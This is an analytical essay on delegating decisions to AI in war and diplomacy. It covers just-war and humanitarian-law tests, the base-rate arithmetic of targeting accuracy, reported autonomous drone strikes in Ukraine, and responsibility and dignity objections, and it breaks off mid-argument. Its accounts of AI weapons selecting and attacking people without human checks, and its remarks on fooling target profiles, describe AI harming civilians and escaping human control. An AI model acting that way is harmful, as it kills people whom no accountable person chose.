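# Where AI should and should not be used in international affairs

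## What is delegated, and the rules it is judged by

Governments, armed forces and international organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, warn of attack, intercept missiles, prepare negotiations, draft speeches and sway opinion abroad. All of these uses can involve delegation, which means letting an AI system make, or largely settle, a decision that a person or institution would otherwise make. Whether a delegation is acceptable depends on which part of the decision the system takes over, and on the moral and legal rules that bind a person who makes the same decision.

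### The steps of a decision and the roles of AI

A decision to bomb a bridge involves roughly the same steps as a decision to impose sanctions. Somebody gathers information, interprets it, draws up options, chooses one and carries it out. This division comes from engineering research on automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who sorted the functions that a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. In politics and war it helps to split "selecting" in two, because the adviser who draws up the options and the leader who picks one are usually different people with different authority. They also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. For example, an officer who used to search photographs might instead check a list that a machine has produced.

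An older scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, measures how much of a task the computer does. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, reproduces a revised version with eight levels, from a person doing the whole task to a computer doing everything autonomously. In between, the computer suggests options, proposes one of them, acts if a human approves, or acts unless a human disapproves. For international affairs, four roles are enough: AI can inform, recommend, act after approval, or act alone.

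Suppose a drone photographs a long vehicle under netting, 300 metres from the edge of a town. The vehicle may be a mobile missile launcher or a rig for drilling wells.

If AI only informs, software picks the vehicle out of thousands of images and estimates, say, an 80% chance that it is a launcher. Analysts consider this estimate alongside their other evidence, and a commander decides what to do, if anything. If AI recommends, the software also ranks the options (strike now, wait until the vehicle leaves the town, keep watching), but the commander still chooses. Software in either role is called a decision-support system.

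When AI acts after approval, the system picks the target and prepares the attack, and a person decides whether to launch it. Christof Heyns's (2013) United Nations *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* gives the example of Taranis, a British prototype combat drone that could search for, identify and locate enemies by itself but could engage a target only when mission command authorised it.

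If AI acts alone, the commander sends a weapon into the area with a stored description of launchers, and it attacks whatever matches. This is an autonomous weapon, meaning that once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Heyns listed two such systems already in use against objects. Israel's Harpy finds and destroys radar emitters, and the American Phalanx system shoots at missiles and aircraft approaching a ship. People remain in what he called the "wider loop" because they set the goals and decide to switch the weapon on. In the example, somebody chose the area, the hour and the description, but nobody looked at this particular vehicle and decided to destroy it.

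The boundaries between the roles are not sharp. A system that acts unless a person objects falls between one that acts after approval and one that acts alone. Heyns thought the power to object might be of little use where the machine processes information in nanoseconds and the supervisor cannot access the information it relies on. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a sentry gun that a commander can switch off at any time, and treats the difference between supervised and unsupervised weapons as one of degree. A system's role can also change with its settings. In 2013 people operated the South Korean sentry robots on the border with North Korea, but the robots had an automatic mode.

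An AI system's recommendation can also determine a decision if the commander has only forty seconds and no other source of information. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, makes this more likely. The system's formal role is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the decision a person has delegated.

The role also does not show how much is at stake. Software that reorders spare parts, for example, acts alone but threatens nobody. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) therefore sorts military AI by its degree of automation and by whether it is directly involved in lethal force. The same criteria work outside the armed forces if "lethal force" is widened to serious harm.

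### The rules on starting and fighting a war

If the two states in the example are at peace, a strike on the launcher could start a war, and the resort-to-force rules apply (lawyers and philosophers call them *jus ad bellum*). If the states are already fighting, the strike also has to satisfy the conduct-of-war rules (*jus in bello*). Both sets belong to just-war theory, the body of moral argument about when states may go to war and how they may fight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* gives the six traditional criteria for resorting to force, here in plain words:

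- Just cause: the war is an attempt to avert the right kind of injury, such as an invasion.
- Right authority: the body that wages the war has the standing to wage it.
- Right intention: that body is pursuing the just cause and is not using it as a pretext.
- Last resort: no less harmful way to achieve the just cause exists.
- Proportionality: the good that the war achieves outweighs the harm that it causes.
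- Reasonable prospect of success: the war is likely enough to achieve its aim.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the treaty and customary law that governs conduct in armed conflict, sets out the conduct-of-war rules in detail. Three of these rules matter most for AI. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive.

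The main treaty text is the first Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but the core of these rules still binds American forces. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia explains in its guide to IHL that distinction is also customary law and binds every state. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2020) also drew on both custom and the Protocol when it listed the rules for a written submission.

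For the vehicle near the town, distinction depends on whether it is a launcher or a drilling rig. Proportionality depends on how many residents the blast could reach and on the military value of destroying the launcher, which, as Heyns pointed out, changes from one moment to the next. Precautions might mean taking a second look from another angle, using a smaller warhead, or waiting until the vehicle drives off. The duty to call off an attack is difficult to apply to a weapon that acts alone. If a bus stops beside the vehicle after launch, the attack goes ahead unless the weapon's own sensors and software detect the change.

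Proportionality is in both sets of rules but means something different in each. In one it applies to a whole war and in the other to a single attack, so a proportionate strike can be part of a disproportionate war.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises against treating the criteria as a checklist. On its account only proportionality and necessity (the general form of last resort) are strictly necessary conditions for a permissible war or act of war, and the other criteria mostly feed into those two. Proportionality compares an act with letting the threat run its course. Necessity compares it with every other way of dealing with the threat: killing an attacker may be proportionate and still be wrong, if knocking him out would have been enough. And since nobody knows the results beforehand, both comparisons have to use *expected* harm, in which each possible harm $h_i$ counts in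 proportion to its probability $p_i$:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

This is where AI can matter even if it only informs. Suppose that the launcher, if it is one, would kill 40 people, and that a strike would kill 10 residents. At an 80% chance that the vehicle is a launcher, the strike averts 32 expected deaths. At 20% it averts 8, fewer than it causes. The commander's values are the same in both cases, and only the software's estimate has moved. (Real judgements are less crude than this. Moral weighing also takes in, for example, whether a harm is intended or merely foreseen, the legal test weighs military advantage rather than lives saved, and a vehicle that is probably a drilling rig fails the test of distinction before anyone does the arithmetic.)

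Most decisions in international affairs don't involve armed force, and international humanitarian law (IHL) doesn't apply to a negotiating brief. But the two comparisons rest on a more general principle, that anyone who causes harm needs a good enough reason. Sanctions and propaganda do harm, so we can also ask whether the good they do outweighs it and whether something milder would have worked.

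### Four verdicts

Under the rules, a particular use of AI is forbidden, allowed under conditions, allowed, or required. The verdict depends on the system's role and setting, so the same system can receive different verdicts in different uses. Heyns wrote that a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with international humanitarian law, but one that must distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might well not.

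A use is forbidden if it cannot meet the rules. Heyns included here autonomous weapons that cannot reliably distinguish fighters from civilians. Some forbidden uses are also red lines, meaning that no benefit in the particular case can justify them. Other uses are permitted with conditions on the place, the target or the people in charge. Heyns considered several, including naming the responsible person in advance, recording every lethal use and reviewing the footage, and leaving proportionality to commanders while the machine handles other parts of the task. Uses that are simply allowed need no rule beyond the ordinary law. Robots that defuse roadside bombs are a clear example.

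People tend to forget that the verdict can be "required." Heyns wrote that if a machine could comply with IHL better than the human alternative, there might be an obligation to use it, much as some human rights groups have argued that an air force with precision bombs should use them in place of less discriminating ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the same argument but counters that current AI systems are unpredictable. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but showing that a machine complies better takes evidence from the conditions in which it will operate, because a good average can hide bad results in the hardest places.

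When there is little evidence, the verdict may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Heyns put it on those who want to deploy autonomous weapons, and asked them for considerable proof about specific uses in particular circumstances. Someone who thinks that withholding these weapons leads to civilian deaths would place the burden differently, and could reach the opposite verdict from the same facts.

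### Conditional and unconditional objections

People who agree that a use of AI should be forbidden may disagree about whether it should stay forbidden if the system performed well enough. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has made both an unconditional objection and a conditional one. It says that machines which make life-or-death decisions cross a fundamental moral line, an objection that would stand however well they performed. It also says that robots could not understand context well enough to obey the laws of war, which engineers could hope to answer by building better systems.

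In *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher compares a human soldier who has sound moral judgement, but is slow and makes mistakes in the field, with a machine that has no grasp of moral reasons. The soldier picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time, and the machine does so 5% of the time. Anyone who objects to the machine only because it makes errors has to drop that objection once the 5% figure is well established. People with an unconditional objection can accept the figure and still reject the machine, as the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser do. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a reply to them, they hold that such weapons would be impermissible even if they decided as well as humans, because the weapons cannot act for the right reasons.

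An unconditional objection, one that holds against every possible machine, could still be outweighed if the machines saved enough lives. Heyns described a stronger kind, writing that if it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, nothing else can justify their use, however technically competent they are. Only an objection that strong supports a red line. A conditional objection supports testing, or a pause until the tests are good enough.

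Legal rules, like better performance, can answer some objections to delegating decisions to AI. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, because a machine's choice came between people's actions and the outcome. A more accurate weapon would still leave that gap when it went wrong, but a legal rule that names a responsible officer beforehand might narrow it.

The scope of the unconditional objection is also open to dispute. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was associated with rejecting that use, but not broadly with views of the six uses taken together. An opinion survey cannot show which objections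 are right, but this one suggests that an argument against autonomous weapons will not, by itself, persuade many people to reject AI that recommends a target to an officer.

### From killer robots to a wider dispute

The debate began with weapons, when Heyns's report of April 2013 called on states to suspend the testing, production, transfer and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on a framework. The Human Rights Council took up the report on 30 May 2013, which the campaign group Article 36 says was the first time states discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum. In 2014 the subject moved to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which states still discuss such weapons by consensus. Other UN bodies then took up other parts of the problem, according to a 2026 interview that Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation gave to Mark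 Leon Goldberg: the Human Rights Council passed resolutions on AI and citizens' rights from 2019, UNESCO produced ethical principles in 2021, and the Global Digital Compact followed, with the Security Council slower to act. By 2026, according to Jungherr and colleagues, the disputes included autonomous drones in Ukraine, AI-enabled target selection reported in the American air strikes on Iran, and a public quarrel between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. Heyns's 2013 definition covered only robots that both select and engage a target, so it excluded software that picks out targets for people to approve.

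## Weapons that choose their own targets: the tests a better machine could pass

When software only picks out targets for people to approve, a person can still refuse. An autonomous weapon removes that chance, so every legal check has to happen before launch or inside the weapon. Some of these checks are classification tasks, such as telling a missile launcher from a drilling rig, and engineers can measure and improve how well a machine does them. Others are judgements about value and context, such as how much it matters to destroy the launcher today.

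### An autonomous attack, step by step

The attack starts with a target profile, the stored description that the weapon compares with what its sensors detect. It may be a radar frequency, a heat pattern or, in recent drones, a category that a computer-vision model has learned from thousands of images. *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) gives "military truck", "person" and fuel storage tanks as examples. The principle of distinction already applies at this stage, so the profile should cover only things that an attacker may lawfully hit. That is easy when the target is an anti-ship missile in flight, which is never a civilian object. It is much harder for "person", since fighters and civilians can look alike, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Choosing a profile is a legal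 judgement about a whole category, and even perfect recognition of that category will not correct a bad choice.

The commander who activates the weapon decides where it will search and for how long. The Turkish news outlet Anews pointed out in November 2026 that this person may not know precisely what the weapon will strike, when, or where. The commander therefore has to judge proportionality for every attack it might make. This is manageable when the weapon searches an empty road for an hour, but hardly when it searches a province for a week. Precautions also require the commander to find out who lives in the area, and AI could help with that.

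During the search, the weapon has to track its position and detect what has changed. Navigation is mostly measurement, and many drones do it by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, but errors can build up. An expert quoted by the Ukrainian news agency UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could make a drone a threat to civilians or to its own side. Some changes are also invisible from the air, such as a ceasefire that began ten minutes ago.

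Matching an object to a target type is the task closest to pure classification. The software gives each object a score and attacks if the score passes a threshold. Someone has to set that threshold, and with a higher one the weapon mistakes fewer drilling rigs for launchers but misses more real launchers. If the targets are people, the weapon must also recognise anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Software can learn to recognise raised hands, but a man lying still beside a rifle may be dying, hiding or taking aim, and the law protects him only if he has stopped fighting.

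People can surrender to a machine when somebody is watching through its camera. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced in 2026 that Russian soldiers had surrendered to a force of drones and ground robots with no infantry, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). The article stressed that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". Nobody has shown that people can surrender to a machine without a human watching through it.

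Just before the strike, proportionality and the duty to call off an attack apply again. Software can count the people within the blast radius, but it cannot determine the launcher's military value from the same image. A commander can make part of this judgement in advance by setting a rule such as "never attack if anyone is within 100 metres". The weapon then only checks facts, and the judgement stays with the commander. This works as long as the situation resembles the one the commander had in mind.

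### What armies have fielded

Weapons that go through all of these steps alone have existed for decades, but the established ones do a narrow job. *Warfare* gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome, which finds incoming rockets by radar and uses facts such as their direction and speed to decide whether to engage.

The AI weapons in routine use in Ukraine do not choose their own targets. An operator locks onto a target and the software completes the attack, even if Russian jamming cuts the connection. A Ukrainian drone hit a Russian tank this way in November 2025, according to the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe in *Lethal algorithms*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from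 around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The estimate covers only how often drones reach targets that people chose, so it doesn't show how well drones can tell soldiers from civilians.

Russia has very probably gone further. CSIS (2026) judged in April that it had likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian analysts found that captured V2Us had a computer powerful enough to run targeting software but no parts that would let an operator control them. The drones also appeared to select targets independently and to coordinate as a group using visual markings.

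The best-documented attack took place on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone, a Molniya, exploded near a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian experts think that AI chose the target, according to Meduza's (2026) summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*. The drone flew in a group of about six, which transmitted no radio signals and had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The experts also said that the code showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise. On their account, operators sent it to the filling station and the software picked the final target there, probably propane tanks. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and never reached them.

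This evidence is strong but has gaps. It comes largely from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. The reporters photographed the minicomputers in two similar drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. No public record shows what the software matched in the last seconds of that drone's flight.

Other reports have much weaker evidence. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 with no connection and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones later found that the targets hit included a couple of soldiers and a truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*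 (2026) notes that Ukraine has not confirmed the test. Ukraine's official policy rules out such attacks. McAuliffe adds that the drones may have followed a pre-set programme, and so may not have selected any targets. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, but there are no reports of deaths from those tests.

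It is also unclear how common these weapons are. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, has said that dozens of Molniya drones that can identify targets independently appear in the Zaporizhzhia sector every day (UA.News, *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*). Activists at UN talks in November 2026 said that some such drones were in use, but not widely (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Experts cited that month by the news agency DPA saw no evidence that fully autonomous lethal weapons were in use (International Business Times UK, *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, 2026).

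Part of this disagreement is about what "autonomous" means. McAuliffe describes the Zaporizhzhia drone as partly autonomous because people chose the general area. By that standard, almost no weapon would count as fully autonomous, since somebody always decides where to send it. If the software chose the tanks, the drone was an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. The word "autonomous" also covers navigation without satellites. Olena Kryzhanivska reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, but only some Russian designs can also find and select targets without an operator.

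### The case for machines over frightened soldiers

The most developed argument in favour of autonomous weapons comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He expected machines to behave more ethically than soldiers, though not perfectly. A machine doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure, while a soldier who waits may die. It has no fear or anger, and it can have better sensors and combine information from more sources faster. It also need not share the human habit of fitting new information to existing beliefs, which Arkin thought contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also report crimes it sees.

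To show that there was room for improvement, Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. These findings are serious and support Arkin's point about anger, but they come from one war and don't measure how often troops shot the wrong person, which is the figure we would need to compare them with a targeting machine.

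In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin went further and, like Heyns, suggested that there might be a duty to use such machines. The legal version of this argument runs through the duty of precaution:

1. Attackers must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapon.
2. For a given attack, an autonomous weapon is available that would achieve the same military advantage with less expected civilian harm.
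3. So the attackers must use it, or not attack.

The reasoning is valid, but the second premise requires the autonomous weapon to be better than every feasible alternative, including a machine with a person checking its choices. Suppose that soldiers wrongly kill 10 civilians per 1,000 attacks, an autonomous weapon kills 6, and the same weapon with a human check kills 4. The duty of precaution then favours the human check. It would favour full autonomy only where the check is impossible, for instance because of jamming, or makes the results worse. Even if each attack satisfies the duty, more civilians can die in total. If the autonomous weapon is so cheap that an army makes 3,000 attacks with it instead of 1,000 with soldiers, it kills 18 civilians instead of 10.

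### What 95% accuracy means in a crowd

A machine can also be accurate in tests and still select mostly unlawful targets. In a district with 20 combatants and 980 civilians, a system that classifies 95% of each group correctly would flag 19 of the combatants, but it would also flag 5% of the civilians, which is 49 people. If the weapon attacked all 68 people it flagged, only 28% of its targets would be combatants.

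In general, if a share $c$ of the people present are combatants, then

$$\text{combatants among those flagged} = \frac{0.95c}{0.95c + 0.05(1-c)}$$

The system is equally accurate in every row of this table, and only the mix of people changes.

| Combatants per 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Combatants as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
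| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 99% |

A city is usually near the top of the table. The open sea can be near the bottom if we count objects instead of people, because most things that fly at a warship very fast and very low are missiles. The setting may also change the accuracy, because people in a city stand behind walls and carry tools that look like weapons. If the system's accuracy in the district fell to 90%, the share would drop from 28% to 16%.

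For 95% of the flagged people in the district to be combatants, the system could wrongly flag only one of the 980 civilians. Engineers may well achieve that, so the example doesn't prove that machines will always fail in cities. Checking the 68 flagged people again would raise the share of combatants among those still flagged to 88% if the new errors were unrelated to the old ones, but errors are often related. A spade that looks like a rifle to a camera will probably look like one again a second later.

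A soldier with the same error rates would do just as badly, but the arithmetic still undermines any claim that a weapon is lawful because it is "95% accurate". The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a 28% chance that someone is a combatant leaves a great deal of doubt. The chance that the person is a lawful target could be even lower, since some of the 19 combatants may be wounded or trying to surrender.

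### Why a good average may not be enough

Test results predict battlefield performance only if the battlefield resembles the test. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the broadcaster NPR that autonomous weapons do not understand context as people do, and that the risk of misidentifying a target is incredibly high. She also said that this objection depends on the technology. In December 2026 the military analyst Rob Lee said automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

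Enemy deception is harder to solve with engineering, because the enemy adapts to each fix. An army that knows a weapon's target profile can disguise its launchers as drilling rigs, or make a civilian vehicle look like a launcher so that the attacker commits an atrocity. The profile may not be hard to learn. Ukrainian experts could study the images and code in the Zaporizhzhia drone because its minicomputer was unencrypted. Camouflage also fools soldiers, but a soldier who makes a mistake may become suspicious, whereas a thousand copies of the same software can all make the same mistake at once.

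Unpredictability is a separate problem from inaccuracy. The ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, which has a predictable trajectory. An artillery shell may miss by 50 metres, but gunners know roughly how far shells scatter and can keep that distance from a school. An autonomous weapon might go wrong in only one attack in 1,000, less often than soldiers do, without anyone being able to predict whether it would then hit an empty field or a column of refugees. Its commander could not estimate the expected harm, which proportionality requires, or reduce it by choosing a different place or time.

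This is a good reason to prohibit weapons whose effects their users cannot foresee and limit, however good their average record, and the ICRC has proposed that states do so by treaty. The objection is still conditional, because it no longer applies when designers and commanders can keep the effects within known limits. They can do this by restricting the weapon to a small area, a short time and a type of target that is always military. *Robots and respect*, a philosophical paper that criticises Arkin's argument, accepts that restricting autonomous weapons to narrow settings may make it much easier to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Arkin wanted to use them only in narrow military situations, alongside soldiers.

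Arkin holds that a machine is good enough if it follows the law better than soldiers do. *Robots and respect* objects that this standard relies on a controversial, essentially consequentialist view, in which only results count. Someone who rejects that view can argue that the attacker owes each civilian proper care, however badly other soldiers behave. The law partly supports this argument, because it requires attackers to take every feasible precaution, and a soldier on trial cannot offer as a defence that the average soldier is worse.

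Even if only results count, a frightened soldier may be the wrong comparison. Someone who flies a drone from a distant base is in no danger either, and so can also wait. Arkin's point about self-preservation therefore favours remote control as much as autonomy. He partly answered this by noting that people who kill from far away can become numb to it.

Many atrocities are deliberate. Arkin's own list of reasons why people kill civilians in war includes revenge, profit and ethnic cleansing. A commander with these motives can use a machine that has none of them. At Zaporizhzhia, people sent the drone to a filling station, which is a civilian object unless it serves a military purpose. Better recognition of propane tanks would only have made that attack more effective.

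Arkin thought in 2013 that machines would outperform soldiers eventually, "but not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until they met international standards. One unsolved problem he named was recognizing people who had surrendered or been wounded. Computer vision has improved so much since then that his timetable is no longer reliable. His demand that the machines be proven first still makes sense, and it suits his opponents too, provided that the weapons are tested in the setting where an army will use them and tested again after each major software change.

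That proof would be hard to collect for the drones now flying in Ukraine. Cutting the radio link protects a drone from jamming but also stops it from sending back video, and the explosion usually destroys whatever the drone has recorded. An army that uses such weapons may therefore not know their error rate. Small Wars Journal warns that they may also leave few operator logs or other traces for checking whether an attack was lawful.

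## Objections that better performance would not answer

People with an unconditional objection to autonomous weapons would reject them even if an army proved that its weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers in the places where it used them. Philosophers disagree about why using such weapons would be wrong. The disagreement matters in practice because some of the reasons apply only to weapons that target people, while others also apply to weapons that target tanks.

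Three imaginary weapons make this easier to test. Assume that each of them outperforms the people it replaces.

- The interceptor is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, which have nobody on board.
- The tank hunter is a drone that searches a stretch of the front for enemy tanks and destroys them, usually killing the crew.
- The person hunter is a drone that searches a town for enemy fighters and settles, for each person it detects, whether to attack.

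Hardly anyone wants to ban the interceptor. An argument that would rule it out, or rule out other weapons that almost everyone accepts, probably has a false premise.

### Who answers for a machine's choice

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general. The paper starts from the ordinary rule that responsibility follows control. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because you could not have prevented that by using it properly. Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory don't fit this rule. One example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift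 had changed its own settings since installation. Some mistakes are also unavoidable when a system learns by trial and error.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and wanted law and moral practice to adapt to them. For weapons, Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, came to a harsher conclusion. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. No sensor failed and nobody gave a wrong order. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

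1. An army may use a weapon only if it is fair to hold somebody responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is not fair to blame the programmers for an autonomous weapon's choices, which they could neither predict nor control.
3. It is not fair to blame the commander, who did not control those choices either.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
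5. So armies may not use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow gave three arguments for the opening premise. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. And the laws of war lose much of their force if nobody can be prosecuted. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* describes a similar worry in legal terms, as a threat to the right to a remedy. Sparrow also considered a machine advanced enough to suffer, and therefore to be punished. An army would owe such a machine the same concern as a human soldier, which would remove the main reason for building it.

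The premise about the commander is the weakest. Sparrow supported it by comparing autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to fully control but too immature to bear the blame themselves. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them. Kony and his adult lieutenants were clearly responsible for the people those children killed, because they gave weapons to people who were unfit to use them. Similarly, someone who hands a learner driver the keys and walks away is negligent even if the learner can nearly drive, and so is an officer who sends out a nearly competent machine.

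Whether the commander has control also depends on what the commander is supposed to control. We can say that people control an outcome if it would reliably happen when they gave the order and would not happen when they didn't. The commander of Sparrow's aircraft does not control whether it bombs this particular column, but does control whether anyone in the area is at risk of a wrongful attack, since there is no such risk without the order. We often hold people responsible for creating risks. If a man shuts his eyes and drops a brick from a motorway bridge, he does not control whether it hits a car or which one, but we would still hold him responsible.

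Unlike the man on the bridge, a commander with a good reason for taking the risk may deserve no blame. But there is more to responsibility than blame. A surgeon whose patient dies during a risky but sensible operation still has to face the family and explain the decision. A commander can do the same for the relatives of someone an autonomous weapon has killed, but can explain only why the weapon was there, not why it picked that person. Records might help, but only if they survive the attack. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and argues that an audit trail can provide the evidence for holding a commander to account.

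Existing law closes only part of the gap. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and did not try to prevent or punish them. A machine cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not strictly apply. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander committed a crime directly, for example by launching an attack that was bound to be indiscriminate. A careful commander whose weapon unexpectedly goes wrong has not committed one.

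Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for the machines' actions. This partly answers the complaint that blaming the commander is unfair, because the volunteer knew the terms. A general whose career depends on how the weapon performs also has a strong reason to refuse a bad one. It would still be hard to justify imprisoning the volunteer for a massacre they neither wanted nor could have foreseen. Dismissing the volunteer, or having the state compensate the victims, would be easier to defend.

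### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would deserve blame for some deaths, but they deny that this is special to weapons. Engineers build a bridge to a required standard of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is. But if the worst rain in 300 years brings down a well-made bridge, it may be nobody's fault, and we don't stop building bridges for that reason. They argue that it could likewise be permissible to use a weapon that wrongly attacks, say, one civilian for every 100 fighters.

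People who cross a bridge benefit from it, but civilians in a war don't benefit from the enemy's robots. To address this difference, Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each run a small risk of death and a government can choose between policies. They add a policy of their own, called G.

| Policy | Who runs what risk | Expected deaths |
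|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Everyone: 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | Everyone: 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million people: 1 in 19 million; 1 million people: 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million people: none; 10 million people: 1 in 1 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it seems unjust because it makes a million people five times less safe than they were, for the benefit of everybody else. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller say that autonomous weapons can be like G, because the attacking soldiers face no risk and the civilians on the other side face less risk than they would from an all-human army. They require that the weapon actually lower the civilians' risk and that this risk be as low as the technology allows.

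Like Arkin's argument, this one works only if human soldiers are the right comparison. They may not be, because the army might otherwise not have attacked at all. Heyns pointed out in his United Nations report that where the public would not support a ground invasion, the alternative to unmanned weapons may be to use no force. People in a village that soldiers would never have reached are then in the same position as the unlucky million under policy F, even if civilians are safer on average.

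The responsibility argument therefore supports a condition rather than a ban. Somebody with real authority has to answer for sending the weapon, and states should settle who that is beforehand. The interceptor meets this condition easily, since the ship's captain answers for switching it on and it normally kills nobody. The tank hunter also meets it if an officer chose the valley and the type of target. Sparrow himself accepted that existing autonomous weapons are like long-range artillery in this respect. A commander who sends the person hunter has to answer for more results that he or she did not choose, but this is a difference of degree.

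Taken further, the argument would rule out too much. Sparrow noted that a version of the problem arises when a fighter pilot relies on software to tell friend from foe. If this problem were enough to make a weapon impermissible, air forces would have to remove much of the software from their cockpits.

### Dignity

Other critics are less concerned with what happens after a death than with how the decision to kill came about. "Machines lack morality and mortality," Heyns told the Human Rights Council, according to JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013), and for that reason they should not have power over life and death. Peter Asaro, in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), argued for a duty not to delegate the use of lethal force to a machine unless a human has determined, in every case, that the force is legitimate. We can state the argument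 like this:

1. Anyone who deliberately kills a person, even an enemy soldier, must recognise that person as a human being.
2. This requires someone who understands what a life is worth to consider whether killing this person is justified.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, nobody does that.
4. So the killing violates the person's dignity, however accurate the weapon is.

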